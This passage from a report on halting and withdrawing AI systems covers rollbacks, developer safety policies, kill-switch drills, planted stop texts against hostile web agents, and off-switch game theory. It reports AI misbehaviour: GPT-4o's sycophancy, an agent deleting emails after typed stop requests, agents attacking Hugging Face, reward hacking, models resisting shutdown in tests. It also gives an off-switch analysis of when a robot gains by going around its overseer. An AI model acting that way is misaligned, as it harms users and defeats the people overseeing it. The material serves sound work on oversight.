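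Supporters can answer that without the pause the chatbot would keep talking, and what it says may be far worse than what a trained counsellor would say. The committee lists more than a dozen cases in which people have linked a chatbot to suicide or violence. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT spent four hours encouraging a suicidal 23-year-old in Texas. The pause would also have come with a warning beforehand and a direct route to a human counsellor. The bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, argues that prompt human intervention can greatly reduce the risk, often within minutes.

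The bill's findings cite crisis counselling research in which pauses reduced emotional intensity. That research only weakly supports this design, because a pause from a counsellor who is still on the line is very different from a chatbot that stops replying. The objection and the reply both depend on how quickly a person steps in, and the bill set no deadline. An earlier version ended the pause after 20 minutes, even if no one had looked at the conversation.

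A deadline of about ten minutes would answer much of the objection, but it would require many staff. The committee cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania. This figure gives a sense of scale, though the bill's trigger is different. If a tenth as many people triggered a pause each week and each review took ten minutes, the company would need about 230 full-time reviewers, plus more for the busiest hours. Without those extra reviewers, pauses would last longest when the most people were in distress.

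### Grok's image editing

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Researchers had found it producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, according to Nolan (2026). Several restrictions followed within a month:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Grok limits image generation and editing on the social network X to paying subscribers |
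| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 1 February | Indonesia restores access on conditions |

The limit to subscribers fails the test, even though it removed the feature from most users. Grok behaved as before for subscribers. Anyone else could regain the feature by paying, and TechSpot reported that the separate Grok app still made images for people who hadn't paid. The limit may still have reduced the number of abusive images, since users had to pay and X holds subscribers' names and card details, but it didn't address what the images showed, which was the problem.

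The national blocks were real suspensions because users could not click past them and only the governments could restore access. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Malaysia's regulator had already sent X and xAI notices demanding stronger safeguards, and that it said the block would stay until effective ones were in place. The blocks cut off people who used Grok to translate a letter along with those who used it to undress strangers in photos, as only the company could switch off image editing alone.

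Indonesia's suspension lasted three weeks. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that it ended after X sent a written commitment, and that an official said further violations could bring another suspension. Malaysia restored access after similar promises, on 23 January according to The Biggish's *Indonesia lifts Grok ban conditionally*. MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) reports that X told Indonesia it had strengthened its technical safeguards, limited certain features and set up incident-response procedures. A technical block that rejects a sexualised edit from every user, including subscribers, would pass the test that the subscriber-only limit failed, and it would not affect the translators. Anyone could check it by submitting the same harmless test image from a paid account, a free account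 and the separate app.

### A thousand risky requests

Suppose an image editor receives 1,000 requests to alter photographs of real people. Of these, 200 would produce a harmful image and 800 are legitimate, such as removing a stranger from a holiday picture. The company is choosing between three measures, with these invented effects:

- **Disclaimer.** A line of text warns against misuse. It puts off 2% of the people making harmful requests and 1% of the others.
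- **Confirmation.** Users must tick a box saying that they have the subject's consent. This puts off 10% of the people making harmful requests and 5% of the others.
- **Block.** A classifier stops 90% of harmful requests and, by mistake, 10% of legitimate ones.

| Measure | Harmful images delivered | Legitimate users lost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 196 | 8 |
| Confirmation | 180 | 40 |
| Block | 20 | 80 |
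| Block, with a person reviewing each blocked request | 29 | 8 |

The last row assumes that reviewers release 90% of the legitimate requests and, by mistake, 5% of the harmful ones. With review, the block burdens legitimate users about as little as the disclaimer does, but review also lets through nine more harmful images and takes 26 hours, if each of the 260 blocked requests takes six minutes.

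The confirmation step loses half as many legitimate users as the block but prevents only a ninth as many harmful images, because anyone willing to make such an image is probably willing to tick a box. Confirmation would work better for preventing mistakes than deliberate misuse, for example by having a customer check the account number before a refund.

Blocking is harder to justify when harmful requests are rare. Let *q* be the share of requests that are harmful. Compared with the disclaimer, the block stops another 88% of harmful requests and loses another 9% of legitimate ones. It is therefore worthwhile when

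harm of one bad image ÷ cost of losing one legitimate user > (0.09 / 0.88) × (1 − q) / q

If 200 in 1,000 requests are harmful, the block is worthwhile when a harmful image is more than about 0.4 times as bad as losing a legitimate user. If only 5 in 1,000 are harmful, the image must be more than about 20 times as bad. That is easily true of a sexualised image of a child, but probably not of a mildly unflattering caricature, for which a disclaimer may be enough.

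The block's figures also assume that people give up after one attempt. If everyone making a harmful request tries up to three times, rewording it each time, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 54 harmful images get through instead of 20. Suspending an account after three blocked requests would keep the number at 54, as long as the person can't open another account.

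## Withdrawing a model that is already in use

When a model itself is faulty, the provider has to change or withdraw it, even though millions of people may depend on it. Blocking requests or suspending accounts works when a few people misuse a sound model, but a fault in the model can appear in any conversation.

### Five degrees of withdrawal

The mildest measure is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. The most severe is to take the model away from everyone. For the refund agent, the range looks like this:

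| Measure | Example | What has to be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | A new line forbids refunds larger than the order | A way to edit the prompt without a new release, and old complaints to try the wording on |
| Disable a feature | The agent stops judging photographs of damaged goods | A switch for that feature, which someone has tested |
| Roll back | The agent returns to last month's model | The earlier version, its prompts and settings, and enough servers to run it |
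| Restrict access | Clerks can use the agent, but customers can't | A reliable way to tell the two groups apart |
| Withdraw fully | Nobody can use the agent | Notice to customers, a fallback, and a list of everything that depends on the agent |

A new system prompt can take effect in minutes because nobody has to retrain the model. But a faulty model may not follow it, just as typed commands failed to stop Summer Yue's agent. A switch that disables a feature is more dependable because ordinary software enforces it.

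A rollback removes a fault by replacing the faulty version with an earlier one. The retailer rents its model, so it can go back only if the provider has kept the earlier version available. It also has to restore the prompts and circuit breaker limit it worked out for that version. The rollback brings back the earlier version's faults too, so if last month's model could be tricked into paying anyone who claimed to be a manager, it can be tricked that way again.

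Restricting access is harsher than a rollback for the people it excludes. It also depends on sorting users correctly, which Anthropic couldn't do when it received the government's order on Fable 5.

Rolling back a faulty model works well in combination with changing the system prompt. Suppose a provider's new model wrongly approves 10% of a retailer's refunds, which comes to 2,880 bad refunds a day, or $115,200. The provider needs 24 hours to move all its customers back to the old version. If it moves them at a steady rate, about half the retailer's cases that day still reach the faulty model, and the retailer loses $57,600. If the retailer first adds a line to the system prompt that prevents 70% of the bad refunds, the loss falls to $17,280.

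Suspending payments for the day would prevent the whole loss, but 25,920 customers with valid claims would have to wait. The $17,280 works out to about 67 cents for each of those customers. If a day's delay costs the retailer more than that per customer in lost goodwill, changing the prompt and rolling back is the better choice. A hospital whose agent mistakenly approved one prescription in ten should suspend the agent at once.

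### Why nobody can recall released weights

All five measures depend on the provider running the model on its own servers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The system prompt, classifiers and account bans are separate from the weights, so a downloader can leave them out and can also train the model further to weaken its refusals.

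The developer can still take down the download page and ask people to delete their copies. If 10,000 people have a copy and 99% comply, 100 copies remain, and any one of them is enough to spread the model again. People with the worst reasons for wanting the model are also likely to ignore the request. Publishing a corrected version doesn't help much, because nobody has to switch to it.

Lawmakers have run into the same limit. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Perez points out that the requirement covered modified versions only if the developer controlled them. He also found that none of the 40 AI governance instruments he surveyed targets model download sites, although these sites could at least prevent new downloads.

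A developer therefore has to settle any doubts before it releases the weights. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), releasing the weights of an existing model can call for a new risk assessment, and testers are expected to account for what outsiders could do by training the model further. A developer can also offer a model only through its own servers for the first few months, so that it can still reverse a mistake.

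### GPT-4o's five days in April 2025

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

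Before the launch, the company had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved:

- **Automated tests.** The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users.** They seemed to like the new version.
- **Expert testers.** Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy never came up explicitly.

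OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update because of a few people's negative impressions, even though the metrics were favourable. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. The post-mortem attributes the choice to the company as a whole and doesn't name the people who made it.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. People tend to like a model that flatters them, so the trial favoured the same behaviour that the thumbs-up signal had encouraged in training. A circuit breaker based on thumbs-down ratings would probably have missed the fault for the same reason. The testers' vague unease was more informative because their job was to judge the model.

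The reversal went as follows:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 and Friday 25 | Released the update |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It still took longer to notice the fault than to reverse it. An instant rollback would have shortened the five-day incident by one day, but a test for sycophancy before the launch could have prevented it.

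The rollback also removed whatever was good in the update, including work on memory and fresher data. Training had blended all the changes into one set of weights, so OpenAI couldn't take out the thumbs-up signal and keep the rest. With smaller, more frequent updates, each rollback would discard less. OpenAI wouldn't necessarily have found this fault sooner, though, since it seems to have come from the combination of changes.

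OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and said it would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. But it announced no rule for when to reverse an update, such as a number of complaints that would start a rollback, so the next reversal would still depend on someone at OpenAI noticing the problem and deciding to act.

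### What withdrawal costs the people who use a model

Four months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were angry. Some had built their work around the old model's behaviour, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

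ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% of them can still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure was low partly because OpenAI had made a newer model the default and kept GPT-4o only for paying users. A count of users also doesn't measure how much each of them loses when a provider replaces a model. Most hardly notice, but a few lose something they talk to every day.

Those few present the hardest problem, because a person who depends on an agreeable chatbot for comfort may be both the most harmed by its flattery and the most hurt by its sudden removal. Advance notice gives such people time to adjust and lets the company direct them to other support, but it also exposes them to the flattery for longer.

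OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back only because it still had the weights and the servers to run them. A provider that deletes an old model to save money gives up that option. If a provider has released a model's weights, it can't take away the copies users already have. This protects people who depend on the model, but it also prevents the provider from recalling a dangerous one.

How much notice to give depends on how much harm the model would do during the notice period. Suppose the retailer's provider wants to retire the model behind the refund agent. Replacing it overnight would cost the retailer $30,000 in emergency work, and two weeks' notice would reduce that to $10,000. The notice saves $20,000, or about $1,430 for each day the old model keeps running. At its usual error rate of 1 in 2,000, the agent makes about $576 in bad refunds a day, so the notice is worthwhile. If 10% of its refunds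 were wrong, it would make about $1.6 million in bad refunds over the two weeks.

### What developers have promised

Large developers publish policies on how they will handle dangerous models. Perez examined four of them in October 2026 and concluded that the three written for the most advanced models provide for delaying development or release but not for halting a model that is already running. The versions he used appear to be the latest:

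| Policy | Before release | Once people are using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Delay development and deployment in two situations | "Strongly consider" a pause |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Withhold release until safeguards are sufficient, and halt development at the highest danger level | An urgent review, and an "immediate reaction as needed" |
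| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Withhold release if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Nothing |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, version 2 (2022) | Describe how to roll back the system and turn off features | Discontinue the system, as one of several options, if it proves unfit for its purpose |

Perez's conclusion is right about firm commitments, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each left themselves some room to act. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing "development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, and pausing deployment could well mean withdrawing a model. The company also publishes a report every three to six months on whether the benefits of its released models justify their risks. If it concluded that they didn't, withdrawal would be the obvious next step. But Anthropic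 could consider a pause and decide against it, and reviews months apart are far too slow for an emergency.

Anthropic's firmer commitments cover only models that could replace all of its researchers and research engineers, or that coincide with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has good safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither commitment applies if even one competitor has a comparable model and is careless with it.

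The company defends this by arguing that a developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument about slowing down training, but a much weaker reason to leave a faulty model in use. Withdrawing the model ends the harm it does whatever competitors are doing, unless users would switch to something worse.

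OpenAI's framework provides for an immediate response when a severe risk develops quickly, such as when new evidence changes the company's view of a model's safety. That response could include withdrawing the model, but OpenAI doesn't say so or describe how a withdrawal would work. The framework also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and GPT-4o's sycophancy fell far below that threshold. OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update nine days after publishing the framework, and reversed the update without relying on the framework.

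Microsoft's standard is older and more general, but it contains the most practical requirement. According to Perez, developers must state how long a rollback or a switched-off feature takes to reach every place where the system runs. A retailer choosing a provider should ask for that number. However, a developer can describe a rollback plan without having a rollback that works, and Perez notes that none of the four policies requires a developer to build the means to interrupt a system.

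European rules go somewhat further. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks to society are unacceptable, although each developer decides for itself whether they are. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how it follows the code, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose risks are too high and to "mitigate and contain" incidents, but it doesn't mention withdrawal. OpenAI says it will reassess a model's risks and update its report on the model if new evidence undermines the case for the model's safety.

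That document requires OpenAI, when it accepts a model's risks, to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so might no longer hold. Those conditions are close to being triggers for withdrawal. If the company published them and said what it would withdraw when each one occurred, customers could prepare a fallback and outsiders could check whether it kept its word.

### What developers stopped in 2026

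OpenAI soon had to apply its framework to Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August 2026 it reported that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's highest danger level, for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also set up monitors that read the model's written reasoning and alert staff, who can interrupt risky activity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

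Other work on Astra continued. This may not have breached the framework's instruction to "halt further development" at the Critical level, because OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule that level out. The instruction also applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, after which development may continue under them. A company that announces its new controls on the same day as the danger can therefore comply without stopping for long.

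By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI was responding to both the attack on Hugging Face and the results for Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing needed.

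OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and described the safeguards OpenAI was preparing for release. Later that month OpenAI decided not to release a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and gave only limited access to it.

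In August, Anthropic took a different position, saying that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But at the end of the month it disclosed two earlier interruptions of its own training. Perez reports that in February it had rolled back the training of its Mythos Preview model after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In April it had frozen some of its training environments.

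Developers and journalists have described many of these decisions as pauses, but they interrupted quite different things:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Type |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic rolls back the training of Mythos Preview | Halt of training |
| April | Anthropic freezes training environments | Halt of training |
| August | OpenAI pauses some internal activities with Astra | Halt of internal use |
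| August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Halt of training |
| August | OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | Postponed start |
| September | OpenAI decides not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld release |
| September | Google limits access to Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted release |

None of these decisions withdrew a model from public use. The clearest such withdrawal in 2026, of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, followed a government order. Developers' actions that year therefore largely fit Perez's reading of their policies, except that OpenAI interrupted work with a model already running inside the company.

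Developers have good reason to prefer stopping a model before release. Nobody had built a business on GPT-6.1 Astra or grown attached to it, so withholding it only made the public wait some weeks. Withdrawing it after release would have disrupted everyone who had started to use it. But a developer can stop a model before release only if it finds the fault by then. GPT-4o passed its tests, and its sycophancy became clear only after release, when the company could write a new prompt, roll the model back or do nothing.

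The table is probably incomplete. Anthropic disclosed its February rollback six months later and its April freeze four months later, and other developers may have stopped training runs without announcing it. Outsiders can usually see when a chatbot is taken offline, but they learn of a halt inside a company only if someone there tells them.

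## Checking that the stop works

Outsiders often have to take a company's word that it has halted something, but the company can be wrong about its own stops. The retailer may have a switch for its refund agent, a manager in charge of it and a written procedure, and still not know whether the switch works or how long it takes. Testing the switch is the only way to find out before an emergency.

### Where the time goes

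Before a faulty agent stops, someone has to notice the fault (detection), someone has to decide to halt the agent (decision), and the halt has to reach the running system (effect). Suppose clerks take 10 minutes to notice that refunds are going wrong, a manager then takes 15 to approve a halt, and an engineer takes 5 more to revoke the agent's password. In those 30 minutes, the agent pays 600 wrong refunds worth $24,000.

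Each delay has a different remedy. The prices here are invented:

| Delay | Loss now | Remedy | New delay | Saving per fault | Price of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, 10 minutes | $8,000 | A circuit breaker that counts flags | 1 minute | $7,200 | $30,000 |
| Decision, 15 minutes | $12,000 | A written rule that lets the clerk on duty halt payments | 2 minutes | $10,400 | $2,000 |
| Effect, 5 minutes | $4,000 | One button that revokes the password | 1 minute | $3,200 | $8,000 |

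The delay in deciding is the cheapest to cut. The rule recovers its cost at the first fault, the button at the third and the circuit breaker at the fifth. Clerks will sometimes halt the agent unnecessarily, but each such halt costs $200, so it would take 42 of them before the first real fault to cancel the gain. With all three remedies, the agent would run for 4 minutes after a fault, at a loss of $3,200.

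The circuit breaker may still be worth buying, because detecting a fault can take far longer than average. If a fault begins at 2 a.m. and the first clerk arrives at 8, the retailer loses $288,000 before anyone can decide whether to stop the system.

OpenAI set time limits of this kind for its own research after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its target is to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, so a slow investigation can't keep a dangerous test running. The two limits add up to an hour, which would be far too long for the refund agent. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical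 Report*.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program and lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had just updated it on seven servers, but a technician missed the eighth, which still held code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. There, a setting meant to turn on a new feature turned on the old code instead. The old code originally had a counter that stopped the buying or selling once an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the code. In 2012, the eighth server turned 212 customer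 orders into more than 4 million trades.

From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing an error message that named the old code. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

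Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and making mistakes. It had no procedure for halting the program and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its engineers tried to diagnose the problem while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too. Rolling back a recent change is usually a sensible first step, but it is dangerous when nobody has confirmed what the earlier version will do.

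A rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have cost Knight almost nothing. The firm was also familiar with automatic stops, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their losses passed a limit.

### Six requirements and a test for each

The retailer can check its own stop against six requirements, using a test account so that no real money moves:

| Requirement | Test | Pass |
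|---|---|---|
| The stop runs outside the agent | Replace the model with a simple program that requests a refund every three seconds and ignores all messages, then trigger the stop | The payment service rejects every request |
| The command is authenticated | Send a stop command from a customer's account, in an email, and under a manager's name without the manager's password | The agent keeps working until a real manager gives the command |
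| Two independent routes exist | Disable one route and use the other | Payments stop within the time limit |
| Someone confirms that activity has ceased | Check the payment service's own records after the halt | They show no payment after the halt took effect |
| The logs survive | Ask an engineer who wasn't there to reconstruct the last ten minutes | The engineer can label every case as paid, unpaid or unknown |
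| Staff practise | Run an unannounced drill on a night shift and time it | The whole stop takes no longer than the limit |

In one case, a stranger got an agent to wipe its files and shut down just by changing his display name. Authentication prevents that, but a slow login costs the retailer $800 a minute. A needless halt costs only $200, so the retailer can authorise many people to stop the system and give them a quick way to prove who they are, such as a staff badge. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can release toxic gas, so its operator has reason to authorise fewer people.

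Having two routes to stopping the agent helps most when they fail for different reasons. If each fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.25% of the time. But if both need the same office login, and outages of that login account for 2 of those 5 percentage points, both fail about 2.1% of the time, or roughly eight times as often. Revoking the agent's password at the payment service and having the bank block the refund account would make a good pair, because different companies carry them out.

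Confirmation that a stop worked has to come from wherever the harm happens. Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and halting an agent at any one of the six places where someone can do so leaves something running. A green light on the retailer's dashboard may show only that the dashboard sent a command. The retailer can find out from the payment service whether money is still moving.

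Logs should go somewhere that neither the agent nor the halt can damage. A halt that wipes a server's memory may destroy the only evidence of which refunds were half done, so investigators would have to start from customers' complaints.

Drills can themselves cause harm. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight ran a weekend test of its recovery systems using made-up data. One trading desk went on using that data by mistake when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and tightened the controls on that one system, but the SEC faults it for never asking whether its other systems could also send out erroneous orders. After a drill, someone should therefore confirm that the real settings are back, and if the drill failed, the operator should examine every system with the same weakness.

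A few successful drills are also weak evidence that the stop is reliable. A stop that fails about 22% of the time would still pass 12 monthly drills in a row about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the retailer needs 59 successes in a row. It can get them in two months by having software test the password revocation on the test account every night. The monthly drills can then cover what software can't test, such as whether the night clerk knows the rule.

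### Typing "stop" into a chat

In February 2026, Summer Yue's agent did not meet the requirement that the stop run outside the agent. Willison (2026) reproduces her account of why it started deleting emails. She had told it to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The same approach had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its earlier text to make room, a step called compaction, and she thought her instruction was lost in the process.

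Her safeguard was a sentence in the agent's working text, so it lasted only as long as that text did. A small trial couldn't reveal this because it never filled the available space. The retailer should test its own agent on its longest complaints and busiest days.

Willison describes screenshots that show the Meta AI director typing three requests to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., including "Stop don't do anything", while the agent kept issuing commands. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that after she ended the process, the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Like the lost instruction, that promise was only text, and it was no better as a safeguard.

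The evidence comes almost entirely from Yue's own posts. A summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it tried to delete them. Both report that her typed commands failed to stop the agent and that she had to end the program on the machine itself.

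A typed word can be a real stop if ordinary software intercepts it before it reaches the model. The day after Yue's post, OpenClaw expanded its list of phrases that work this way, according to the release notes for test version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026). The additions include "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and "do not do that". Yue had typed both, though OpenClaw doesn't mention her in the notes.

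The software halts the agent only when the whole message is a listed phrase. This prevents an ordinary sentence such as "stop putting receipts in that folder" from halting the agent, but a frightened user has to guess the right wording. "Stop don't do anything", which any person would understand, isn't among the phrases the notes give. A button avoids this problem, as long as it still works when the agent is busy.

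### Stopping an agent that someone else runs

The retailer can revoke its own agent's password, but it may also face other people's agents, such as one that files thousands of false refund claims. The retailer cannot access the model or program behind those agents and may not know who runs them.

Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, when its own defences detected and stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Fortune (2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. When Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, the company still didn't know which model was responsible. It had worked out within hours what the agents had done from logs of more than 17,000 events, but the logs didn't show who owned the agents. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and announced it the next day. Perez's figure of four days fits a count from Hugging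 Face's disclosure.

A victim can therefore protect its own servers without knowing the source of the attack, but only the operator can halt the agents. During that week, anyone else the agents attacked would have had nobody to contact about halting them.

Some researchers have tried to halt such an agent directly by placing text where the agent will read it. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built a test called KILLBENCH to measure how well this works on agents that browse the web. They gave agents 550 harmful tasks, including collecting personal details, harassing people and scanning websites for weaknesses. They placed a stop text on the second web page each agent opened, so every agent that hadn't already refused would read it.

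The tests covered five models and four kinds of agent: an ordinary agent, one that could also process images, one with standing instructions to ignore stop texts, and one that used a model with its safety training removed. Without a stop text, two of the models, Gemma4 and Grok-4.3, completed more than 90% of the harmful tasks.

Lee and colleagues tried four stop texts. They also ran one model, GPT-5.2, on 250 harmless tasks to see whether the same texts would halt an agent that was doing nothing wrong:

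| Text on the page | Hostile agents that halted at once on reading it, average | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 79% |
| A direct command to stop | 46% | 1% |
| A text found by automated search, meant to convince the model that its task is illegitimate | 47% | 22% |
| A legal warning citing computer-crime laws | 23% | 2% |
| A string of characters optimised on another model | 4% | 48% |

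Results varied widely around these averages. The text found by automated search halted 98% of runs in the best case, an image-reading agent built on Grok-4.3. When agents had instructions to ignore such texts, it halted 16% of runs and the direct command halted 8%. A hostile operator can add those instructions in a minute. The legal warning halted only 0.16% of runs by the model without safety training, while the direct command and the text found by search each halted more than a third.

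These figures are also close to a best case for the defender, because every agent was sure to see the text. A real agent might skip the page or drop the text while processing it. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they measured whether the agent halted, which isn't quite the same as whether it did harm.

The damage to harmless agents is the bigger problem. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a shop's website and 1% are hostile. Based on GPT-5.2's results, the searched text would halt about 50 of the 100 hostile agents and prevent about 5,600 harmless tasks, more than 110 for each hostile agent halted. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as payments and account settings, and regard it as a stopgap until websites and agents have an authenticated way to communicate. For the shop, closing the account that files the false claims would be more reliable,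 since it works regardless of how the agent interprets the page.

If text on a web page can halt an agent, as in these results, text in a customer's email may be able to halt the refund agent too. Any customer could stop an agent that obeys every stop message it reads, so the stop command should reach the program through a separate, authenticated route.

### Why an agent might accept a stop

An external stop is easier to rely on if the agent doesn't work against it. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. Researchers call the willingness to accept outside correction *corrigibility* and have tried to establish mathematically when an agent would have it.

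Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) approached the question as a game between a robot and a person in *The Off-Switch Game*. The robot wants what is best for the person but isn't sure whether a certain action would help. It can take the action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow or veto it. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. The choices are then worth:

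- **Take the action:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−15) = 2.5
- **Switch off:** 0
- **Defer to a perfect overseer:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is best because the person vetoes the action exactly when it would do harm. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of the action and E means the average over the robot's beliefs, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to a reliable person is worth at least as much as the better of acting and switching off. A robot that is unsure whether *U*, the value of acting, is positive therefore gains from leaving that person in charge of the switch.

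Real overseers make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

7(1 − e) − 4.5e = 7 − 11.5e

This falls below 2.5, the value of simply acting, once *e* exceeds 4.5/11.5, or about 39%.

An overseer who allows every action, good or bad, leaves the robot with 2.5, the same as it would get by acting alone. Missed vetoes therefore waste the benefit of oversight but never make it worse than having no overseer. Needless vetoes can make it worse, because if the overseer blocks every bad action but also more than 64% of good ones, the robot does better by going around the overseer. In this model, a circuit breaker that trips constantly gives the agent a reason to avoid it.

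Greater confidence has a similar effect. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 8.75 and deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 9.5. Acting becomes the better choice once the overseer errs more than about 7% of the time. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing from a veto. This is a serious weakness, because an agent that is certain and wrong most needs stopping. The argument also assumes that the agent is trying to benefit the person. An agent trying to maximise a score has no such reason to accept a veto that would lower it.

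### Learning without avoiding interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how halts could affect an agent that learns from rewards. Its example is a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, and carrying earns a larger reward. When it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and bring it indoors.

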